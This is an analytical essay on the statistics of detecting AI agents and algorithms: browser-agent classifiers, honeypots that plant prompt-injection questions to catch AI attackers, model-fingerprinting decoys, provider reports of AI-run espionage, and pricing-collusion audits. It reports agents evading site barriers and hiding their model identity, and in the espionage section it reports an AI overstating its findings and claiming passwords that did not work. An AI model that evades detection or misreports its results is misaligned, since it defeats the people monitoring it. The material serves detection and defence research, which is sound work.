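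A detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. Choudhary and colleagues found that one measure, the straightness of the cursor's path, caught every agent only because it flagged every session. Agents made up a third of the test sessions, so only a third of the flags were correct.

When the researchers retrained their classifiers with "AI agent" as a third category, the classifiers missed no agents. The researchers attribute the earlier failures to two-way detection, because a classifier with only human and bot categories cannot label an agent correctly. But the retraining also added several hundred examples of the same agent used in the test. A shop that adds the category still has to collect examples of each new agent or assume that it behaves like the earlier ones.

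### The signal comes from the software

Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to pause while the model processes and then act in a burst. When they removed every measure of this pattern, the classifier still detected all the agents. The number of mouse movements recorded per second and the variation in click duration were enough. Both measures reflect how Playwright, the program that carried out Claude's clicks, operates the mouse. It doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a human hand does.

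The other two studies also suggest that an agent's software affects the traces it leaves on a website. Kang and colleagues ran three open-source agents on the same language model, and their classifier still separated the three perfectly. Wang and colleagues found that the source code of one agent, Skyvern, sets a delay of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, and they measured a delay of 9.5 milliseconds on their site.

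A flag based on such a signal is therefore evidence of automation in general, since a script that checks a shop's pages for broken links could also trigger it. The signal, unlike the word patterns that text detectors rely on, should persist when the model changes, but it can disappear when the software changes. The browser fingerprint of ChatGPT's agent changed during Wang and colleagues' experiment. Developers can also deliberately make agents look more human. A shop that measured 95% power would have to measure it again after each major update. None of the three studies tested its detector on later versions of the same agents.

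### Thirty people and no false alarm

Kang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes on 30 people, but by the rule of three its false-positive rate could still be about 10% (9.5% by the exact calculation).

| Study | People | Human sessions | Agents | Highest false-positive rate that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 30 | 30 | 6 | 9.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 56 | 546 | 7 | about 5%, counting people |
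| Choudhary and colleagues | counted by session | over 14,000 available | 1 | unknown without the number of people |

The 546 sessions in the second row came from only 56 students, about ten each, and a student who pastes text into forms will probably do so every time. If the sessions of one student had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the 546 would provide about as much evidence as 100 independent sessions, and the limit on the false-positive rate would be about 3%. If each student's sessions were all alike, the 546 would provide only as much evidence as 56 independent sessions.

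Splitting the data by session makes this worse. With ten sessions per student and a random fifth set aside for testing, nearly every student in the test data also appears in the training data. The classifier can then do well by using patterns specific to those students' typing and computers. Putting all of a student's sessions in either the training data or the test data would avoid the problem.

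Agent sessions also resemble one another. Choudhary and colleagues tested their classifiers on 2,299 agent sessions, retrained them ten times on different selections of the data, and pooled the results into 22,990 predictions. The classifiers missed no agent sessions, so the researchers calculated that power was at least 99.98%. But the pool counts every session ten times, including many that the classifiers had trained on. All the sessions also come from one model using one automation program, so the figure is almost no guide to the power to detect any other agent.

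The source of the human data also matters. Kang and colleagues had all 30 people use the same laptop to protect their privacy, so the human network data describe one machine. Choudhary and colleagues took their human sessions from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Those sessions contain no typing or scrolling. Detection stayed perfect when the researchers removed the affected measures, but different scripts had recorded the people and the agent, which alone could produce some difference in the mouse data.

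Real customers vary much more. A customer on a phone leaves no mouse path, and one whose browser fills in the delivery address leaves no keystrokes. A blind customer who navigates by keyboard may leave neither. If 3% of customers have habits that always trigger a detector, a sample of 30 people has a 40% chance of including none of them (0.97³⁰). The researchers would then see no sign of the problem.

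### What a flag means to a shop

If a shop has 100,000 sessions a day and 2% are from agents, a detector with 95% power flags 1,900 of the 2,000 agent sessions. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 customer sessions, so only about 28% of flagged sessions are from agents.

| False-positive rate | Customer sessions flagged | Agent sessions flagged | Share of flags that are agents |
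|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,900 | 95% |
| 1% | 980 | 1,900 | 66% |
| 5% | 4,900 | 1,900 | 28% |
| 9.5% | 9,310 | 1,900 | 17% |

A test on 30 people with no false alarms is compatible with every row. To establish the second row, the shop would need to test about 300 customers without a false alarm, and to establish the first, about 3,000. Recruiting 3,000 people to shop under observation is expensive, but a large retailer could afford it. The shop could also use sessions from before browsing agents existed, as the admissions researchers did with old applications, provided that it was already recording mouse movements and hasn't redesigned its pages since.

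### Blocking, checking or doing nothing

A shop with 6,800 flagged sessions, 4,900 of them from customers, can block them all, show them an extra check or leave them alone. The cheapest choice depends on how much harm an agent does. Suppose a blocked customer costs the shop $4 in lost profit, and one customer in 40 gives up at an extra check, so the check costs an average of 10 cents per customer. Suppose the check stops half of the agents and a block stops all of them.

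| Action on the flagged sessions | An agent session costs the shop $0.20 | It costs $1 | It costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $380 | $1,900 | $95,000 |
| Extra check | $680 | $1,440 | $47,990 |
| Block | $19,600 | $19,600 | $19,600 |

With these numbers, the check is the best choice if an agent session costs the shop between about 50 cents and $20. A price-comparison agent that uses a little server time probably falls below that range, and an agent trying stolen passwords may well be above it. Blocking is better than doing nothing only if an agent does more than 2.6 times as much harm as losing a customer.

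The check is worth using only if it stops enough agents, and Wang and colleagues note that browsing agents can solve CAPTCHAs. If the check stopped only a tenth of agents, it would cost $2,200 in the middle column, more than doing nothing.

Some agents also bring in money. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser and its shopping assistant, argues that "easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Blocking an agent that was about to buy something loses a sale, just as blocking a person does. Detecting automation doesn't distinguish that agent from one copying the catalogue, so a shop may do better to act on what a session does, such as a hundred failed logins, than on whether a person or an agent is behind it.

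### Agents that identify themselves

An agent's operator can identify the agent to a shop by signing its requests. In Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard that Wang and colleagues describe, the operator signs part of each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. Anyone can copy the browser name sent with a request, but forging a signature requires the secret key. As with a watermark, a match is very strong evidence that the request came from that operator's agent, and the false-positive rate doesn't depend on how a customer types.

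A missing signature is weak evidence because signing is voluntary. Four of the seven agents in the FP-Agent study, including Comet, did not sign their requests, and those that do can choose which ones to sign. If 40% of agent sessions carry a signature, its absence only lowers the probability that a session comes from an agent from 2% to about 1.2%.

Signatures also make a flag on an unsigned session less likely to be correct. In the shop with 100,000 sessions, 800 of the 2,000 agent sessions would now be signed. The detector would flag 1,140 of the other 1,200, along with the same 4,900 customer sessions, so the share of correct flags would drop from 28% to 19%. A shop should therefore be more careful about accusing unsigned visitors as more agents sign.

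An operator also needs a reason to sign its agent's requests. If shops use signatures to block agents, an operator whose agent can pass as a human customer does better by not signing. This conflict is central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon requires AI agents to act openly in its store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" its attempts to identify Comet's agent, and it sued a few days later. According to the complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. If so, whatever signal the barrier used stopped working within a day.

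On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). About a week later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

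The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but the browser itself contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

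Better detection would not have made that claim succeed, because under this ruling the customer would still be the one who accessed the site, even if Amazon could prove that Comet's agent had made every click in a session. Network addresses are also of little use for telling Comet's requests from the customer's own, since both come from the same address.

Detection matters more for enforcing Amazon's terms of service, because the company has to know which sessions break them. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute is still open, and no order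 now keeps Comet out of the store.

Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have some other way of recognising at least part of Muse's traffic. Users who send Muse to the store see a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violates the conditions they agreed to. By showing this message, Amazon accuses the account holder of breaking a contract, so it needs a much lower false-positive rate than it would for a puzzle that any customer might be asked to solve.

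## AI attackers in server logs: the honeypot studies

A honeypot is a decoy server that looks poorly protected and records everything an intruder does on it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, so researchers can treat every visitor as an attacker. They still have to work out whether an AI agent sent the commands. The null hypothesis is that an ordinary script or a person did. Scripts that scan the internet for weak passwords produce nearly all the traffic. A honeypot may log millions of events, with only a handful from AI agents, so even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false detections than real ones.

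### An embedded question and a stopwatch

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a project that the AI safety group Palisade Research began in 2024. The researchers ran decoy servers at ten internet addresses, using a modified version of Cowrie, a standard honeypot for SSH (the protocol for logging in to a server remotely). They placed messages addressed to language models in the login banner, the output of common commands and some files. One message mentioned a secret command that required the name of the first US president. An ordinary script can't interpret the message, and it can't pass by copying text back because the answer isn't on the screen.

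A person could also answer an embedded question, so the researchers measured response times too. Agents they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o usually replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people need several seconds to read, think and type. The researchers label a session a "potential" AI agent if it answers a question, and "confirmed" if it also responds quickly. The question is needed to rule out scripts, because most of the scripts that attacked the honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds.

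The researchers based the time limit on tests of their own agents, and a slower model would exceed it. The fast session that Reworr and Volkov present as an example had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, which is at the limit. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a blog post by Reworr, puts the limit at about 1.5 seconds and gives an average of 1.6 seconds for what appears to be the same session. In another session, the attacker answered the embedded questions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers suspect this was a person following the instructions, though they can't rule out a slow agent. According to the blog post, they had not yet measured the method's accuracy, so its power and false-positive rate are unknown.

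### Three confirmed agents in 16.6 million interactions

Palisade Research's honeypot logged 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential AI agents in about three months. The latest count on the project's website, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, runs into December 2025 and includes 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution. If three events occur in a given period, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over a period of that length is 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both limits by the number of interactions gives an interval for the share of interactions that came from AI attackers.

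| Detections | Share of interactions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 potential, first three months | 1 in 1.0 million | 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 520,000 |
| 14 potential, to December 2025 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 2.2 million to 1 in 710,000 |
| 3 confirmed, to December 2025 | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 27 million to 1 in 1.9 million |

The interval for the 14 potential agents is too narrow because the agents came from only seven addresses, two of which account for eight of the 14. If each address is a single source, the 14 detections carry about as much information as five independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1 in 3.7 million and 1 in 510,000.

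These are also shares of interactions, not attackers. Scripts guessing passwords account for most of the interactions, so an agent that breaks in with a few well-chosen commands adds very little to the count. The busiest address alone made 156,368 attempts. If the average attacker made 1,000 attempts, there were about 16,600 attackers, and the seven suspect addresses were about one in 2,400 of them.

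The intervals account only for chance, and errors in the test could matter much more. If the test catches only a tenth of AI agents, the three confirmed detections represent about 30 agents. Reworr and Volkov also note that attackers who pursue well-defended targets may never touch a weakly protected decoy. But a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 17 false detections in 16.6 million interactions, more than all the potential agents combined.

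The detections are still fairly convincing, because a script is unlikely to have supplied the name of a president. A person could have done so, especially after the researchers published examples of their messages. One correct detection is enough to establish that AI agents were attacking servers, and the three confirmed cases make that likely. We can learn little from them about how common such attacks were, except that agents this test can catch were very rare on these decoys.

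### Why nearly all alarms can be false

A security team monitoring a working server faces an older version of the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to a small office network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so two records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, about a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms are false.

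Power matters much less than the false-positive rate. In Axelsson's example, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, reducing power from 100% to 70% lowers the share of genuine alarms only from 66% to 58%. He concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. Based on studies of power stations and factories, he thought operators would probably stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. Several detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high for his example.

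The numbers for AI attackers are similar. Suppose a server logs 10 million sessions, and one in 100,000 comes from an AI agent. A detector with perfect power flags all 100 of those sessions. If its false-positive rate is one in 1,000, it also flags about 10,000 of the others, so 99% of its alarms are false. The next table gives the share of alarms that are genuine for other rates, again with perfect power.

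| False-positive rate | 1 session in a million is AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

A second, independent test can remove most of a weak detector's false positives. Suppose the server shows an embedded question to the 10,100 flagged sessions, and half of the agents but only one in 10,000 of the other visitors answer it. About 50 agents and one other visitor remain, so 98% of the final detections are correct. However, the second test misses half of the agents that the first one flagged.

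Showing that a detector's false-positive rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 non-AI sessions without a false alarm, by the rule of three. Old server logs could supply those sessions for a detector that uses only logs, but not for one that relies on an embedded question, because nobody in those sessions saw the question.

### The base rate since 2025

Axelsson did not expect intrusions to become common enough to change his calculation. But AI agents' share of attacks can rise much faster than the total number of attacks, and Palisade's figures end in December 2025. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-run attacks, came out in July 2026, and that criminals and spies were using it by late August. If AI agents now account for one session in 1,000, the same detector whose alerts were wrong 99% of the time would be right in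 about half of them.

Newer decoys also record behaviour in more detail. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, summarises an account that Amazon Web Services published on 3 December. One of the company's honeypots posed as a server offering tools to AI agents. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, the visitor chose the tool that returned cloud credentials. It carried out 94 actions without a syntax error.

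Speed and a lack of typing errors suggest software, but a script that searches for the word "credentials" would also be fast and make no typing errors. Working through a server full of invented tools is better evidence of a language model, because nobody could have written a script for those tools in advance. The 94 actions were about eight seconds apart on average, so a rule that required an average response time under 1.7 seconds might have labelled this session human.

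Embedded questions may also have lost power, because newer models often recognise them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up a test server with a message asking for the attacker's model, and had five recent models attack the server in 30 runs. No model gave its own name. In all 21 runs whose reasoning the researchers could use, the agents called the message a prompt injection (an instruction planted to manipulate a model), and in 12 of them they also called the server a trap. But agents responded to the message 27 times, mostly with blank or made-up answers. Palisade's first test needs only a response, so it may have lost less power than the 30 failures suggest.

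### Which model carried out the attack

*Say Shibboleth*, published in November 2026, is mainly about identifying the model behind an attack and its harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs its commands. The researchers built decoy services that hand over something valuable, such as a login key, only after the visitor completes what looks like an ordinary formality, such as stating which model it is using or writing a short report on a planned change. Both the stated name and the writing style serve as clues.

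The researchers tested 15 models in four harnesses on seven kinds of attack, with six runs for each pairing of model and harness. On the two decoys that record both the agent's stated name and its writing style, they identified the right model in about 91% and 92% of runs. Agents often gave several names, including those of retired models, so the researchers took the first plausible name that wasn't on a list of common false ones. That rule alone was right in 88% to 90% of runs on those decoys. Writing style alone was right in 45% and 54%, far above the 7% expected from guessing among 15 models but too unreliable to support an accusation.

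| What the classifier had not seen | Both clues | Writing style alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 91–92% | 45–54% |
| The kind of attack | 91–92% | 36–54% |
| The harness | 90–92% | 41–51% |

Accuracy therefore holds up for unfamiliar harnesses and tasks, mainly because a stated name doesn't depend on either. The researchers never left a model out of the training data in these tests. They also refined the decoys by repeatedly testing them on five of the same 15 models, so accuracy may be lower for a new model. Only the stated name can identify such a model, because there is no sample of its writing for comparison. A small public deployment did record a visitor that identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not in the test set, but nobody can check whether that was true.

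A separate decoy identified the harness in 92% of runs from its technical behaviour, such as how long the harness lets a slow command run. The decoy made six errors in about 72 runs, so the 95% interval is roughly 83% to 96%.

Attackers can try to hide their model. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, accuracy from the stated name and writing style together fell from 95–100% to 8%, because the method accepts any plausible name. Accuracy from writing style alone fell only from 81% to 77%. These figures are higher than in the main test partly because the classifier's training data included every model, harness and task. Accepting a stated name only if it belonged to a known model raised the combined accuracy to 79%, but every false name in the experiment belonged to a model outside the known set.

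None of the runs came from a person or an ordinary script, so the study has no false-positive rate for Palisade's question. Its 90% is the chance of naming the right model when an investigator already knows that one of these 15 carried out the attack. Even then, the chance that a result is correct depends on the base rate of the model it names. Suppose the method is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 14 models. If the named model accounts for half of all AI attacks, the result is about 99% likely to be correct. If it accounts for 1%, the figure is about 56%.

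Knowing the model also doesn't reveal who used it. In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes Agent. The team knew this because the agent had accidentally put its working directory online, including its session logs. Those logs show that the agent's independent attacks all failed. The same person stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems in campaigns that Unit 42 classed as manual, though a coding assistant may have helped to prepare them. Anyone who knew only that this attacker used an autonomous agent might have wrongly credited the agent with those intrusions.

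Victims rarely see this much of the attacker's side. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which the attacker told investigators during negotiations that AI agents had done the work. That claim is weak evidence on its own, because an extortionist benefits from seeming formidable.

### What the model's provider can see

A company that runs the model does not need embedded questions, because its records contain users' instructions and the model's commands. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose targets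 and approved important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

A victim could have measured the speed of the attack, at times several operations per second, but speed alone would not have distinguished an AI from a conventional script. Anthropic knew that Claude was involved because the requests had gone to Claude, but it was uncertain whether the user was a criminal. The attackers claimed to work for security firms and be testing defences, which is a common and legitimate use, so the provider's null hypothesis is that the customer is an honest security tester.

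The base-rate problem applies here too. If honest testers far outnumber attackers, many of the customers that a classifier flags will be honest. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to ban 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That count isn't comparable with the three agents that Palisade confirmed, because a banned account need not have run an autonomous attack, and one account can attack many servers.

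| | Victim or honeypot | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI involved? | Inferred from behaviour | Known from its own records |
| Which model? | Inferred from writing or stated names | Known |
| Was the purpose criminal? | Usually clear | Inferred, since honest testers send similar requests |
| Did the attack succeed? | Often visible in the server's own logs | Uncertain, since the model may report false successes |
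| Attacks using other companies' models | Visible if they reach the server | Invisible |

In the espionage case, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so its logs would overstate the damage. A provider's records can also point to the wrong customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the requests came from that company's account.

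### Checking a provider's account

Outsiders could verify little of the 2025 report. It named no victims and contained no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their logs. Anthropic based the 80–90% estimate on request volumes, speed and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. Providers also have a commercial interest in making their models look capable and their safeguards look effective. The account may still be accurate, but readers have to take the estimate on trust unless a court or regulator can obtain the logs.

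The 2026 report is easier to check because it includes technical indicators of compromise and connects a Russian espionage operation to an attack method that Microsoft had described independently in July. In the Unit 42 case, OpenAI reported that its systems had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the attacker. Agreement between companies with separate records is much stronger evidence than a second statement from the same company.

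Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts on detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. They conclude that many of the most revealing traces, such as a provider's internal logs, are unavailable to outsiders. They rate activity at inhuman speed as a poor clue because it is easy to imitate. When an attacker runs an open model on private hardware, no provider has logs of the activity, and the traces on the victim's server may be the only evidence.

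Third parties sometimes hold useful records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public archive of urlquery.net, a service that scans web pages on request. They found three attempts to hack public data providers and about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. They separated higher-confidence from moderate-confidence evidence and linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. Anyone can download their data and challenge the attribution.

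## Pricing algorithms: auditing sellers for collusion

Anyone can see a petrol station's prices, but the software that sets them is usually hidden. A competition authority that suspects a group of sellers of collusion has to determine both whether an algorithm sets a seller's prices and whether those prices stay above the competitive level. The algorithm could be anything from a rule that undercuts the cheapest rival by a cent to software that learns from its own sales. Answering one question does not answer the other, because an algorithm can set competitive prices and people can fix prices by telephone.

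### Sellers whose prices follow a rival's

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, looked for algorithmic pricing by the merchants who sell alongside Amazon on its website. Over about four months in 2014 and 2015, they recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes. They compared each seller's price for a product with three targets: the lowest price among the other sellers, the second lowest, and Amazon's own. They flagged a seller if its prices had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with a target, the p-value was at most 0.05, and the seller had changed the price at least 20 times.

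This rule flagged 2.4% of all sellers (543) and 38% of those who had changed any price 20 times or more. Lowering the minimum from 20 changes to ten raised the count to 918. Chen and colleagues had no list of sellers known to use algorithms, so they could not measure the false-positive rate or the power of either version.

The p-value condition adds little, because a correlation of 0.7 across 20 independent observations already has a p-value below 0.001. Successive prices are far from independent, though, and two prices that both drift down over an autumn will be strongly correlated even if neither seller watches the other. The minimum of 20 price changes is also low. The longer of the two recording periods lasted 12 weeks, so a seller could reach the minimum by changing a price by hand every four days. Some individual cases are more convincing, such as a seller who quickly matched every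 new lowest price from four competitors. The method also misses any algorithm that sets prices from stock levels or demand and ignores the three targets.

The 20-change minimum also affects comparisons between flagged sellers and the others. Flagged sellers typically kept a product on sale for 30 days and the others for 15. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithmic sellers hold more stock, but a seller needs time to make 20 changes, so the rule is more likely to flag sellers whose offers last longer.

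### Petrol stations that changed their habits

German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, which gives researchers an unusually complete record. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the prices of 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018 to find out which had adopted pricing software and what happened to their margins. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it responded to a rival's change.

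For each habit, a statistical test compares behaviour before and after every week and picks the week with the sharpest difference as the break. Assad and colleagues classed a station as an adopter if the breaks for at least two of the three habits fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in mid-2017, about when trade publications reported that the software had become widely available in Germany.

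Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that its final version dropped the size of price changes from the set of habits and added responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station then needed breaks in two of four habits, and about 20% qualified. This reasonable change of definition reduced the number of stations counted as adopters by about a third.

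Some coincidences are bound to occur, because the test picks the week that best fits a break in every series, even one in which nothing changed. If three such weeks fell at random within a 100-week period, at least two would be within four weeks of each other about a quarter of the time. Requiring each break to be large would reduce that figure. The concentration in mid-2017 is better evidence of real changes, since coincidences would be spread over the whole period. But two breaks are not independent evidence of an algorithm, because a station that starts changing its price more often will probably also respond to rivals sooner, whether the cause is new software or a new manager.

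The most awkward evidence is a denial by the Danish software firm a2i, which told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. They had chosen the pricing habits they looked for to match what a2i promised its customers, and a German trade magazine had reported that a2i's product was on sale in Germany. Another supplier, Kalibrate, did have contracts with German petrol brands, so the study does not depend on a2i. But Harrington (2024) writes that a2i's software "was widely adopted in Germany" and cites the same study's results, although the study only inferred adoption from price patterns.

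Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. The census would show directly which stations use pricing algorithms, and researchers could compare it with the results of the price-based method to measure that method's error rates.

### How mislabelled stations distort the effect on margins

In the 2021 draft, adoption raised a station's margin by about 0.8 cents per litre, or 9%. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. Where two stations shared a postcode, margins rose by 38% if both adopted and did not rise if only one did. The figure for the same comparison is 28% in Assad's working-paper abstract. Clark and Ershov report that, in the final version, adoption raised margins by about 15% overall, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all adopted. Margins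 in those small markets rose only if every station adopted, also according to the abstract of the published paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024).

Wrong labels can bias such estimates downward or upward, depending on the method. Suppose adoption adds 1 cent per litre, and the labels have 70% power and a 10% false-positive rate. Two brands have equal numbers of stations. One promotes the software, and half of its stations adopt it, compared with 10% of the other brand's stations.

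Comparing labelled adopters directly with everyone else underestimates the effect. Across both brands, 75% of the labelled adopters actually adopted, as did 12.5% of the remaining stations. The two groups differ by only 62.5 percentage points in true adoption, so the measured effect is 0.63 cents. Assad and colleagues expected this kind of bias from stations that had adopted before their data began, because those stations would show no break and be counted as non-adopters.

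Their main results, however, come from another method. Well-run stations may be both more profitable and quicker to adopt, so the researchers compared stations according to how many other stations of the same brand had adopted. In the example, the promoting brand has 40 percentage points more adopters, which raises its average margin by 0.4 cents. But 40% of its stations are labelled as adopters, against 16% at the other brand, a gap of only 24 points. Dividing 0.4 cents by 24 points gives an effect of 1.67 cents, two-thirds higher than the true effect of 1 cent. The inflation factor is 1 divided by the difference between power and the false-positive rate. The same difference is used to correct a flagged share of essays.

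That calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to brand. If a brand's head office introduced a new pricing policy in 2017 without any software, many of its stations would change their pricing behaviour at the same time and be counted as adopters. The method would then attribute the policy's effect on margins to the software.

In a market with two stations, both must be labelled correctly. If each label is right 75% of the time, independently, only 56% of the markets with two labelled adopters really have two. Mislabelling alone does not so easily explain the contrast with stations that have no local competitor, although labelling errors may differ there because response time is a weaker sign of adoption without a nearby rival.

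Even with perfect labels, a higher margin would not prove collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple algorithms that react to rivals' prices can raise prices in a model where all the firms compete. The German data contain a more specific clue. Where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise, and margins began to climb only about a year after adoption. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

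### Measuring collusion by regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that tests for collusion without establishing what kind of software a seller uses. The seller has to show that its prices were close to the most profitable response to its rivals' prices. A member of a cartel can't show this, because it holds its price above that level and would gain, at least at first, by undercutting the others.

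The audit measures that forgone gain as calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned per round by consistently replacing each price it used with another, with its rivals' prices unchanged. A round is one price decision and the sales that follow. In the audit's standard example, two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. If the sellers competed, they would charge 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose they charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead. The first seller then earns about 0.169 per round, up from 0.159. It could have earned about 0.175 by charging 0.50 while its rival stayed at 0.65, so its regret is about 0.006.

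Calibrated regret measures how much more a seller could have earned by replacing the prices it charged, with a separate replacement allowed for each price. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that can recognise buyers with little to spend and charges them 0.30, while charging everyone else the collusive price of 0.66. No single price for all buyers would have earned more, so the seller has no regret under a simpler measure that considers only single prices. The seller would have earned more by lowering 0.66 to 0.60 and still charging buyers with little to spend 0.30, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

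For a seller with unit cost c, the formula is

regret = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) × [(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)].

T is the number of rounds, πₜ(p) is the probability the seller's algorithm gave price p in round t, and xₜ(p) is the demand at that price, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bracketed term is the gain from charging q instead of p. The formula uses the best replacement q for each price p and adds up the average gains.

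### From sales records to a verdict

For every round, the seller hands over the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probabilities from which its algorithm drew the price. The regulator needs neither the source code nor the rivals' records, but it must set a range of plausible costs.

The records don't show what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the auditor estimates it. Suppose the algorithm had a 5% chance of drawing a particular price. The auditor multiplies the sales by 20 in rounds where the algorithm drew that price and enters zero for the other rounds. Averaging these entries over many rounds gives the right demand at that price. But each entry is either zero or 20 times the real sales, which is why the audit needs so many rounds.

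The 2024 audit works only if every price has some chance of being selected in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes that condition. For a price that the algorithm could not have selected, the auditor assumes the highest demand that fits the data. This is the demand at the next lower price in use. If there is no lower price in use, the auditor assumes that every buyer would buy. The regret calculated this way is called "pessimistic" because it is the highest that the seller's records allow.

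The auditor then picks the cost in the plausible range that makes the regret smallest, and adds an error margin. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret that the regulator tolerates. If the lowest probability of any price in use is the same in every round, the margin is

margin = k × p̄ × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α)/T).

Here k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, π is that lowest probability, and α is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. The sample-size theorem says that the audit is reliable once

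T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

With that many rounds, a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose a seller has five possible prices, the highest of which is 1. Its algorithm chooses each price with a probability of at least 10%, the regulator tolerates a regret of 0.05, and α is 5%. The logarithm is ln(1,000), or 6.91, so the first factor is 13.8. The second is (5/0.05)², or 10,000, and the third is 11², or 121. Their product is about 16.7 million rounds.

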